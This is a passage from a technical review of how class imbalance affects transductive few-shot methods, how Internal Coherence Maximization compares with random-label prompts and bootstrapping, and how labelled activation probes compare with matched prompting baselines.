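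where u gives every class the share 1/K and KL measures how far p̂ is from u. Rewarding entropy is therefore the same as penalising any departure from equal shares, even if the departure is correct. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty.

### Drawing the class shares at random

Veilleux and colleagues kept the 75 images but drew new class shares for each test from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. The procedure is to draw one positive number per class from a gamma distribution, divide each number by the total, multiply by 75 and round so that the counts still add up to 75. If the five numbers are 3.2, 0.8, 2.0, 0.4 and 1.1, their total is 7.5 and the batch contains 32, 8, 20, 4 and 11 images of the five classes. A perfect ranking forced into five groups of 15 would get at most 15 + 8 + 15 + 4 + 11 = 53 images right, or 71%.

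A parameter a controls how uneven the shares are. Very large values give almost equal shares, and at a = 1 every possible set of shares is equally likely. Veilleux and colleagues used a = 2 for the main tests because they thought batches with only one class would be rare in practice. They averaged accuracy over 10,000 batches.

The table shows their results on mini-ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, with the smaller of their two networks. The balanced scores come from adding the reported losses back to the unbalanced scores.

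| Method | One label per class: balanced | Unbalanced | Five labels per class: balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average, one image at a time (SimpleShot) | 63.0% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| PT-MAP | 76.9% | 60.1% | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| TIM, with λ re-tuned | 71.8% | 67.3% | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| Entropy-min | 63.6% | 58.5% | 82.1% | 74.8% |
| LaplacianShot | 70.1% | 65.4% | 82.1% | 81.6% |

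With one label per class, switching from balanced to unbalanced batches took PT-MAP from 14 points above the one-at-a-time method to 3 points below it. Veilleux and colleagues summarise PT-MAP's losses as 18 to 20 points, but the full range across their datasets and networks is 16.8 to 20.4. More than half of the batch methods did worse overall than the one-at-a-time methods, whose scores barely changed because they do not use the rest of the batch.

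The fixed column sums explain most of PT-MAP's loss. The limit above averages about 76% over random draws with a = 2. PT-MAP's best score on unbalanced batches from any dataset was 74.0%, with 20 labelled images per class. In the same setting, it reached 91.7% on balanced batches. More labels could hardly help, because the method was already close to the limit set by an even split.

This is evidence against assuming equal class shares when they are unequal, but not against optimal transport, which also allows unequal column sums. Hu and colleagues had already tested alternatives to equal shares with two classes and 100 unlabelled images. On uneven batches, PT-MAP still beat their method that classifies images one at a time, both when they gave it the true shares and when they specified only that each class had at least 30 images.

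LaplacianShot, which encourages similar images to get the same label, lost only half a point on unbalanced batches with five labeled images per class, and it stayed ahead of the method that classifies images one at a time. So a batch can contain useful information that does not depend on knowing the class shares.

### Repairing the loss

With its original settings, TIM lost about 18 points, but lowering λ alone reduced the drop to about 4. Removing the entropy reward altogether lowered accuracy from 67.3% to 42.2% with one label per class, but raised it from 82.3% to 85.5% with ten. The reward seems to be needed mainly when there are too few labels to separate the classes.

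Veilleux and colleagues also proposed a new loss, α-TIM, which replaces both entropies with a more flexible version. For the class shares it is

H_α(p̂) = (1 − Σ p̂_k^α) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. With a larger α, it is still highest when all classes are equally common, but the penalty for moderate departures from equal shares is smaller relative to the penalty for putting everything in one class. In the example with 32, 8, 20, 4 and 11 images, the correct shares incur 13% of the maximum penalty under ordinary entropy, 6% with α = 3 and 1.4% with α = 5.

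On unbalanced mini-ImageNet batches, α-TIM scored 67.4% with one labelled image per class and 82.5% with five. These scores were 0.1 and 2.7 points above those of the re-tuned TIM, and both beat the one-at-a-time method. α-TIM was also less sensitive to a poor choice of α than TIM was to a poor choice of λ. But Veilleux and colleagues chose both α and λ using labelled, unbalanced validation batches, so correcting for imbalance this way required labels and some idea of how unbalanced the test batches would be.

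### A test in which imbalance hardly mattered

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. *TAFSSL* (Lichtenstein, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2020) uses principal component analysis or a related technique on the whole batch to look for a few directions in the image features that separate the new classes well, then groups the images along those directions. Making the class sizes unequal lowered accuracy by at most one point.

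The TAFSSL batches were less uneven than the Dirichlet ones. Each class had 15 images plus a random number between zero and R, with R at most 50, so a class had between 15 and 65 images and made up at least about 5.5% of its batch. In the Dirichlet draws, about one class in twelve is rarer than that, and some are missing entirely. A class's share typically differed from an equal share by about a third of the equal share in the TAFSSL test and by 60% of it in the Dirichlet test. A method that forced an even split could have reached about 86% accuracy on the TAFSSL batches, compared with 76% on the Dirichlet ones.

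The batches also grew with R, from about 100 images at R = 10 to about 200 at R = 50. More unlabelled images can help a batch method, which may have hidden some of the harm from imbalance. The TAFSSL methods assign each image to the class that fits it best, without fixing how many images each class receives. Veilleux and colleagues did not test TAFSSL, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the milder imbalance and how much to the method. LaplacianShot's small loss on the harsher test suggests that the method matters a good deal.

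### Later tests with missing classes

Martin, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) later tested a more extreme imbalance in *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets*. They gave methods labelled images of 20 classes but drew each batch from only five of them. An even split over 20 classes assigns only a quarter of the batch to the five that are present, and PT-MAP, which assumes such a split, scored 25.8%. A simple method that classifies each image separately scored 54.1%. They proposed PADDLE, a method that favours assignments using few classes. They acknowledge that it would not be the best choice when nearly all classes are present, and that methods which assume balance may suit cases where the classes are known to be balanced.

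Methods that assume a batch contains few classes can fail just as badly. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) tested batch methods on CLIP, a model that matches images with written class names and so needs no labelled images. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy averaged 65.2% over 11 datasets. TransCLIP, a batch method, raised it to 70.3% when it processed whole datasets with every class present, but lowered it to 38.9% on batches of 64 images from one to four classes. A method designed for batches with few classes reached 70.3% with two to ten classes but only 29.5% with all of them. The paper's own method, StatA, keeps each class close to CLIP's description of it unless the batch contains many images that seem to belong to it. Its average accuracy ranged from 67.4% to 70.4% across the seven tests on single batches.

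Huang, Liu and colleagues write in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) that most methods and benchmarks still assume that all classes are equally common. Rahman and Maass report in *GRAFT* (2026) that batch methods often do worse than zero-shot answers when few classes are present.

A method could instead estimate the class shares from the batch, as Mohammad, Behera and colleagues (2026) do in *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*. Their estimate starts from the average of CLIP's zero-shot predictions. But they show that when few classes are present, those predictions include far more classes than the batch contains, so their method limits how far the batch can change the classifier when the evidence looks unreliable.

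### What applies to yes-no questions

Raw zero-shot and contextual calibration classify one question at a time. CCS, batch calibration and a forced even split use the whole batch, so a balanced test can favour them as it favoured PT-MAP. A year before the CCS paper, its first author, Burns, co-wrote *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021), which studies what happens when a classifier shifts new data to have the same average as its training data. In one example, two equally common classes are centred at −2 and 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a cut-off of zero gives 97.7% accuracy. If seven eighths of the new data come from the lower class, the average falls to −1.5. Moving it back to zero puts the lower class at −0.5, and accuracy drops to 73%. The subtraction in CCS gives the same 73% in the one-axis example when seven eighths of the answers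 are "Yes".

The effect also appeared in real networks. Matching the averages and variances inside a network raised accuracy on corrupted images from 72.3% to 83.6% when all ten classes were equally common. With only one class present, accuracy fell below 50%.

The size of the losses does not carry over to yes-or-no questions, because it depends on the number of classes and on how the shares are drawn. With a = 2, the average limit on accuracy for evenly split predictions is 81% for two answers, compared with 76% for five classes. Such draws would also rarely resemble a search for malicious code, since only about 6% of them would have one answer making up less than 10% of the questions. A test that varies the share of "Yes" answers should therefore include the shares expected in use.

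The one-at-a-time method is also not always a safe fallback. In the image tests, it was a sound classifier with labelled examples of every class. A language model's raw zero-shot answers, however, can have a strong label bias. A forced split may then improve them even on unbalanced data, as it did in the earlier worked example with 10% "Yes". So if a batch method still beats raw zero-shot on unbalanced questions, its lead may come from the cut-off.

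## Internal Coherence Maximization compared with random-label prompts

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) beat calibrated answers by a few points but stayed well below probes trained with labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) made a much larger claim for a later method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They reported that models trained on their own labels were about as accurate as models trained on correct ones, on tasks where zero-shot answers were often no better than guesses. In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of that improvement they could get with simpler techniques. The simplest was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt.

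Both teams mainly used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Such a model may contain much of the information a task requires but still give the wrong kind of answer when prompted with a single question.

### How ICM scores a set of labels

ICM turns each task into a list of claims, which the model marks "True" or "False", and looks for the labels that fit together best. The first part of its score, mutual predictability, measures how well the model can guess each label when the prompt contains all the other claims and their labels:

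P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

The second part, I(D), counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The total score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α, usually 50, sets the weight of mutual predictability.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Suppose the claims for honesty and correct code are labelled true and the other two false. If the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the other three, P(D) is 4 × log 0.9, or −0.42. Labelling the claims for honesty and cheating true, and the other two false, is also consistent, but those labels follow no common idea. If the model assigns each of them a probability of only 0.3, P(D) is 4 × log 0.3,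 or −4.8.

Marking all four claims "True" would make the labels very easy to guess. If each label has a probability of 0.95, P(D) is −0.21, which is better than for the sensible labels. This solution contains two contradictions, and the sum counts each one twice, once in each order. Even so, its total score is about −14, while the sensible labels score −21. The penalty alone is therefore too weak to prevent contradictions. Wen and colleagues also found that maximising the score left many contradictions in practice, so ICM also repairs them directly.

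If every comparison appears in both directions, the repairs leave exactly half of the claims marked "True", which is the correct share by construction. They also cancel label bias, because a general preference for "True" raises the model's scores for both directions equally, so it does not change which is higher.

### The search

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up step by step:

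1. Pick a few examples, typically eight, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Draw another example and give it the label that the model finds more likely, with all the current labels in the prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if U(D) rises. If U(D) falls by d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T).
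5. Lower T and go back to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls slowly. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, and a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. It can draw the same example again and correct an early mistake. On average, it needed two to four steps per label. Researchers then put the labelled examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

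Wen and colleagues found that without the eight random labels in the first step, the model lacked the context it needed for the task and performed close to chance. Starting with random labels on every example often trapped the search in a poor solution. ICM therefore included a random-label prompt, but none of the main baselines did.

### Results against the original baselines

Wen and colleagues used three standard datasets. The model judged whether solutions from GSM8K and answers from TruthfulQA were correct, and which of two replies from Alpaca was more helpful and harmless. In a fourth task, it judged which of two blog posts a man had written. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks.

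The four main baselines were zero-shot answers from the base model, zero-shot answers from a commercial chat model, correct labels, and labels from human annotators. The base model's prompt contained text that Anthropic had optimised to make base models behave like assistants.

| Task | Zero-shot | CCS | ICM labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 48% | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
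| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Better reply (Alpaca) | 50% | 53.0% | 68.0% | (human labels: 65.5%) |
| Author's gender | about 65% | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

Measured from these zero-shot scores, ICM recovers 96% of the gap on GSM8K and 97% on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, ICM was more accurate than training on ordinary human labels, which came from one annotator per example, while the test answers came from a majority vote of four.

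ICM's lead over CCS is harder to interpret, because CCS trains only a linear probe, while ICM's labels can be used to fine-tune the whole model. Shrivastava and colleagues tried a probe with an objective based on mutual predictability. It did about as well as CCS on a few other datasets, where both were often close to the supervised ceiling.

Wen and colleagues wrote that their results at first seemed too good to be true. They reran the experiments from a file without labels, and one of them replicated the findings on a Claude 3.5 Haiku base model with separate code. They also tested whether any labels of similar quality would have worked, by adding random errors to correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Prompts with ICM's labels did substantially better. This demanding check rules out the explanation that the models simply tolerate noise. But the altered labels still contained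 considerable information about the right answers, so the test does not show how well prompts work with labels that contain none.

They also built a task on which ICM should fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and that one counted as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. The model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so labels that fit this idea could not recover the rule. The failure also makes it less likely that correct labels were leaking into the shared code, since a general leak would have produced high scores here too.

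### Prompts with random labels

To make a random-label prompt, Shrivastava and colleagues drew a few examples from the training set, randomly labeled half of them "True" and half "False", and placed them before the test question. They then compared the model's scores for the two words, as in zero-shot prompting.

On Alpaca, one example with a random label brought accuracy within a point of that achieved with correctly labelled examples. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. With two examples, random-label prompts recovered the 53% to 93% of the gap already mentioned. Fine-tuning the model on training-set labels generated with random-label prompts recovered 62% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

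One likely reason for these gains is that the examples show the task and answer format even when their labels are random. Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier research in which examples improved a base model's performance regardless of label quality. An even mix of labels may also weaken the model's preference for one answer word. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on balanced data, close to the zero-shot scores on GSM8K and Alpaca. Both teams mainly measured accuracy, which cannot distinguish a better cut-off from a better ranking, though a calibrated zero-shot baseline or AUROC could.

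Changing the baseline has a different effect on gap recovered than on the gain in points. If random-label prompts recover a share r of the gap above zero-shot and another method recovers a share m, then the other method recovers

(m − r) / (1 − r)

of the gap that remains above random-label prompts. A method with m = 96% would recover 91% of the remaining gap if r is 53%, but only 43% if r is 93%. A method that reaches the ceiling recovers 100% against any baseline. ICM's claim to match correct labels therefore does not depend on the zero-shot score, but the number of points it adds does. In prompting experiments on GSM8K, random labels reached about 61% and correct ones about 68%. With zero-shot at about 51%, the most that any unsupervised labels could add without beating the correct ones falls from 17 points to 7.

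### Bootstrapping and consistency

Shrivastava and colleagues then tried to close the remaining gap with bootstrapping, in which a model's answers become the examples in its next prompt. The procedure is much simpler than ICM's search:

1. Collect zero-shot answers for a random part of the training set.
2. Draw eight of these claims, four that the model marked "True" and four that it marked "False".
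3. Put them in a prompt and label a new part of the training set.
4. Draw 128 of the new labels, again half of each kind, and use them as examples for the test questions.

For fine-tuning, the last prompt held 32 examples. The model labelled training claims in batches of 512 and was trained on each batch before labelling the next. More rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points to prompting accuracy, and starting from random labels instead of zero-shot answers made little difference.

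Two additions to bootstrapping had very different effects. Reusing only the model's most confident answers, 64 of each label out of 512, helped on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after several. The other addition was to make the labels consistent between rounds. On Alpaca, the higher-scoring direction of each comparison is marked "True" and the other "False". On GSM8K, the highest-scoring solution is marked "True" if its score is above zero, as are any others with the same numerical answer. The rest are marked "False". Bootstrapping with consistent labels recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% in fine-tuning.

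On GSM8K and Alpaca, fine-tuning did not require bootstrapping. Training on zero-shot answers that had been made consistent worked almost as well as training on correct labels. On Alpaca, the consistency rule uses only the order of two scores, so it could not produce useful labels unless the zero-shot scores already tended to rank the better reply higher. This suggests that a badly placed cut-off, rather than a lack of knowledge, probably caused at least some of the poor zero-shot accuracy.

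The version of ICM that Wen and colleagues used for their largest experiment closely resembles this simpler method. It begins with zero-shot labels and makes them consistent. It then splits the data into groups, fine-tunes the model on all but one group, relabels that group and repeats. It has no step that accepts or rejects individual labels. With labels from this version, they trained a reward model, which scores an assistant's replies, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. This is good evidence that unsupervised labels can be useful in practice, but not that ICM's original search is necessary.

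The even split between "True" and "False" examples is an assumption about label balance. Shrivastava and colleagues got similar results when they drew each random label independently, but those labels were also balanced on average, and the training sets were approximately balanced too. If true claims were rare, most of the claims that the model marked "True" would be false, as with the rough labels for malicious commands. Bootstrapping would then produce a prompt in which most of the "True" half was mislabeled.

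### Faults in the prompt and the consistency rule

The stray space at the end of ICM's prompts caused trouble because the Llama token for a word usually includes the space before it. In ordinary text, a separate space token therefore appears mostly before numbers. The model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt had an extra space at the end, it continued with a distance in kilometres. The most likely next tokens for the test questions were also mostly numbers, so the scores for "True" and "False" came from the small probability that remained.

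This fault could have made the original baselines look weak, but it may also have lowered ICM's scores. Shrivastava and colleagues could not rerun ICM with a corrected prompt, so they used ICM's scores from the original paper. Their comparison may therefore be somewhat unfair to ICM.

The fault in the TruthfulQA consistency rule favours ICM. Wen and colleagues describe the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", which requires no labels. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in use relied on the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their correct labels matched, and different labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its country's government, and the answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong. The rule forces the model to mark all four "True" or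 all four "False", so if the model knows that Rome is a capital, it gets the other three right as well. Marking all four "True" may also lower mutual predictability, because the answers are incompatible.

Such a rule can raise label accuracy without any improvement in the model. Suppose a question has five answers and the model labels each correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the rule ties the five labels together and the majority decides, all five are right 84% of the time. The rule applied only to the training labels, not to the test answers, so the leak affected the final score only through better training data. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to make their results comparable, so the TruthfulQA scores of their own consistent methods may also be too high.

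### A gap that shrank from 15 points to 3

The experiment on authors' gender was meant to show that ICM could elicit superhuman abilities. Five annotators correctly identified the post written by a man 60% of the time, while ICM reached about 80% accuracy, the same as prompts with correct labels. Zero-shot accuracy was about 65%, so ICM seemed to have recovered almost all of the 15-point gap between zero-shot prompts and prompts with correct labels.

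When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the baselines, accuracy was about 75% zero-shot and about 78% with many correctly labelled examples. They do not know the reason, though differences in the prompt may explain part of it.

| | Zero-shot | Correct labels | Available gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | about 65% | about 80% | about 15 points |
| Shrivastava and colleagues | about 75% | about 78% | about 3 points |

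When the gap is only 3 points, gap recovered is no longer a useful measure, because a one-point error in a method's accuracy changes the result by 33 percentage points, compared with 7 when the gap is 15 points. The claim that the model is better than people at this task still holds and looks stronger, because the model's zero-shot answers beat the annotators by about 15 points. But an ability that already appears in zero-shot answers is not latent knowledge, so there was little latent knowledge for ICM to extract.

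On this task, random labels lowered accuracy significantly below the zero-shot score, so the range of 53% to 93% applies only to the other three datasets. One round of bootstrapping was enough to match the accuracy of correctly labelled examples. Because random-label prompts can do worse than zero-shot prompts, a fair comparison needs both scores.

### Larger training sets and failed reproduction

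The simple methods did about as well as correct labels only when there was little training data. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 examples per dataset, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. With these larger sets, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for correct labels but less, and in most cases not at all, for the simple methods. Accuracy for some of these methods fell to between 50% and 55% within two passes through the data, because the model kept training on new labels from its own updated versions. Labelling everything once at the start prevented this drop, but accuracy still did not rise as much as it did with correct labels.

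ICM may have the same limitation, but Shrivastava and colleagues did not test it on the larger sets. If its GSM8K accuracy stayed at 77% while the ceiling rose by 10 points, gap recovered would fall from 96% to 72%. The extra labels probably taught the model something new, so the drop would not necessarily mean that ICM had missed latent knowledge.

The team also failed to reproduce ICM with its public code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. The team would have needed correct labels to know when to stop the search at its peak. Other researchers told the team about similar problems.

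Computing time was another obstacle. Each step of the search runs the model once for every example labelled so far, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end graphics processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

Later users have reported more success with ICM. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied it to everyday moral judgements and reached at least 81% accuracy with each of four open models. The failed runs are therefore a reason to doubt that the published code works reliably, but they are weak evidence against the method.

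Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their data had the three convenient features that Canavan and colleagues later removed. They also do not expect simple prompts to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, particularly where the model is familiar with a consistent but false belief that people hold.

### Whether mutual predictability matters

Wen and colleagues considered mutual predictability the most important part of ICM, but the follow-up recovered nearly the whole gap without using it as an explicit objective. Fabien Roger co-authored both works. In a comment on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the forum post that announced ICM, the follow-up team's mentor wrote of having become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another commenter, who was also trying to replicate ICM, thought that consistency and prompt words such as "truthfulness"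 contributed much more.

The evidence on how much ICM needs its consistency check varies by dataset. When Wen and colleagues removed the check, ICM did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always gave every claim the same label. In *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, the programmer mychiffonn left out the consistency repair step and reached 56% to 60% accuracy on 100 TruthfulQA examples. This is far below the published result, but the test was small and used different models.

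Removing mutual predictability from the objective does not necessarily remove it from the results. Bootstrapping chooses each new label by what the earlier labels make likely, so its labels tend to become mutually predictable as well. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop this idea mathematically. They define coherence as the log-probability of all the labels together, adding them one at a time:

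log P(y₁ | x₁) + log P(y₂ | x₂, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x₃, y₁, y₂) + …

ICM instead predicts each label from all the others. Qiu and colleagues treat this as a two-way variant of the same objective and show that simple bootstrapping can approximate the one-way form. If they are right, the bootstrapped baseline is closely related to ICM but needs less compute, and its success shows only that ICM's compute-intensive search is unnecessary. Random labels are a cleaner comparison because nothing makes them coherent.

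*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) presents evidence that coherence does matter. Feng also co-wrote the ICM paper. In the study, models predicted the opinions of particular groups, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party. With Llama 3.1 70B, examples with ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy on an international survey and 81.9% on an American one, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% for correct labels. Labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent did about eight points worse on both surveys, and on the international one they did no better than having no examples at all.

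That last result seems to conflict with the success of random labels, which are both inaccurate and incoherent. The difference probably comes from the type of model used. Mahbub and colleagues gave their examples to chat models, which can already answer in the requested form, so only the content of the labels could help. Base models also had to learn the form. A random-label prompt would test this explanation, but Mahbub and colleagues included neither that nor a bootstrapped prompt. Their experiment is therefore evidence that coherent labels work better than incoherent ones, but not that ICM works better than methods that produce coherent labels with less compute.

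Alizadeh and colleagues likewise compared ICM with zero-shot answers, chat models given human-labelled examples, and fine-tuning on human labels. On everyday moral judgements, ICM raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from 65% to 86%. It is unknown how much of that 21-point gain a base model would get from a few random labels.

The test of social bias pairs articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, as in "women have the right to equal pay", and counts a failure when a model does not affirm the right. Base models failed in 12.0% of cases, chat models in 9.9% and ICM in 4.1%. This test cannot distinguish less bias from a stronger preference for the label "True", because the expected answer is always affirmative and mutual predictability is higher when every claim gets the same label. A procedure that marked every claim "True" without reading it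 would have no failures.

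## Probes trained on labels compared with prompts given the same labels

The papers that introduced Contrast-Consistent Search and Internal Coherence Maximization used methods trained on labels only as a ceiling. Other researchers treat a labelled probe's lead over the model's own answers as evidence of latent knowledge. But such a probe has often learned from thousands of correct answers, while a zero-shot prompt contains none, so part of the lead may come from the labels instead of the activations.

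Labels set a probe's threshold, which raw zero-shot prompting leaves at zero. They also define the task. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. A complaint about negligence on a building site counted as high-stakes, but a quarrel about where to have dinner did not. Examples like these show what counts as high-stakes more clearly than the phrase itself does.

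A probe can also learn from labels something that the model never computed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The activations contain information about the headline's topic, so a probe could learn from the labels which topics editors put on the front page, even if the model does not represent front-page status.

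### Giving the labels to the model's answers

A matched comparison gives the baseline the same labels as the probe. There are several ways to do this, listed here from the least flexible to the most:

| Baseline | Rule or procedure | What the labels set |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted threshold | Answer "Yes" if s(x) > τ | One number, τ |
| Slope and offset | p(x) = σ(a·s(x) + c) | Two numbers, a and c |
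| Labelled prompt | Put k questions with their correct answers before x | The text of the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | Lower the average of −log P(correct answer given x) | The model's weights |

To fit τ, a researcher sorts the model's scores on the labelled questions and picks the cut-off that makes the fewest errors. This correction raised the smallest model's accuracy from 50% to 81% on the logic task of Villuri and colleagues. The probe reached 89.8%, so the threshold accounts for 31 points of its 40-point lead over the uncorrected prompt. Contextual calibration reached 55.9%, because its estimate of the bias depended heavily on the filler text.

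A threshold fitted to one prompt may not suit another. When Villuri and colleagues reused τ with a different phrasing of the question, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings produced similar biases, but 63% to 75% if the biases differed by two standard deviations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports the same problem with probes, where a threshold set on one dataset of harmful requests did not transfer to another.

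Adding a slope usually leaves accuracy unchanged. If a is positive, p(x) is above 0.5 exactly when s(x) is above −c/a, which is still a threshold on s(x). The slope matters when positive examples tend to score lower than negative ones. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 4 billion parameters to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, its AUROC was 0.03, so it ranked nearly all the valid conclusions below the altered ones. Changing the threshold can't correct this ranking, but a negative slope would reverse it and give an AUROC of 0.97.

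Fitting a slope and offset to labels can also make probabilities more accurate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the probability that a model wrote at the end of its forecast had almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758). The written probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 0.093 on average, and the probe's by 0.044. However, the probe could learn from its labels how confident to be. A matched baseline would use the same labels to fit a slope and offset to the written probabilities.

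Worked examples in the prompt can have much the same effect as setting a threshold. With four examples, the small model's accuracy on the logic task rose to 81.4%. Its average score moved from 4.64 standard deviations above the cut-off to 0.01, while AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The comparison with the probe is still not fully matched, because the probe had trained on 1,160 labelled conclusions.

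Which method scores higher can depend on the number of labels. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) studies models that generate human movement. With 25 training prompts, a single-feature baseline scored 0.783 at predicting balance, and a probe on an internal layer scored 0.617. With 200 prompts, the probe scored 0.863, and a trained readout of the model's own estimate of the movement scored 0.889. The paper concludes that a lead is evidence about the model only if it persists as the training data grow.

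### Fine-tuning on the same labels

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with the answers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correctly answered questions. The last column below is the probe's accuracy plus the difference they reported.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL's own answers | Linear probe | Fine-tuned GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
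| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 76.1% | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1% | 63.5% | 67.5% |

On CREAK, the probe scored 12 points higher than the zero-shot answers but 4 points lower than the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may have taught the model new facts, so the probe could still have found latent knowledge. But the result shows that a gain this large does not require access to activations. GPT-J's own answers also scored exactly 61.8% on BoolQ, which suggests that both models may have given the more common answer almost every time. Fitting a threshold would have tested this.

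Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' success to more accurate probabilities on uncertain questions. CREAK was the only dataset on which they found many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. The model's outputs also contained information that the probe missed. On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6% accurate, but a weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%.

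*Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) tested whether models such as BERT and GPT-2 understand what a word means in context. Fine-tuning the models and adjusting their output probabilities both improved accuracy, but neither did as well as a probe.

In a larger comparison, McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using synthetic conversations, and fine-tuned smaller models on the same data. They tested both on six other datasets, in which half of the conversations were high-stakes. The probes had about the same AUROC as fine-tuned or prompted models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. This makes it unlikely that the probes' success came from the labels alone, but the probed model was much larger than the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access to activations.

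Comparing a probe with a prompt on the same model is more informative about latent knowledge. When asked directly without labels, Llama 3.3 70B tended to rank the conversations better than the probe that read its activations. The experiment therefore gives no sign that the model had knowledge of the stakes that it could not state. The probe did need about a million times less computation than the larger monitors, because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Adding labelled examples from the test domains raised the probe's performance above the prompted model's, but the prompt still had no labels.

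Equal class sizes also make these monitors look more useful than they would be in practice. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms.

### Control tasks

A probe that beats a matched baseline may still have learned the task itself. The control task mentioned earlier, in which random labels replace the real ones, comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their probes assigned each word in a sentence to one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in the training of ELMo, the language model they studied, would lead it to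 represent these tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

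The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the larger network can memorise nearly any set of tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

The test depends on words that recur, because a probe that memorises the random tag of "cat" during training can use it again on the test sentences. Questions about facts usually appear only once, so even a very flexible probe that memorised random labels for the training questions would score about 50% on new ones. For such questions it is more useful to keep related examples out of training, as Villuri and colleagues did with whole forms of argument.

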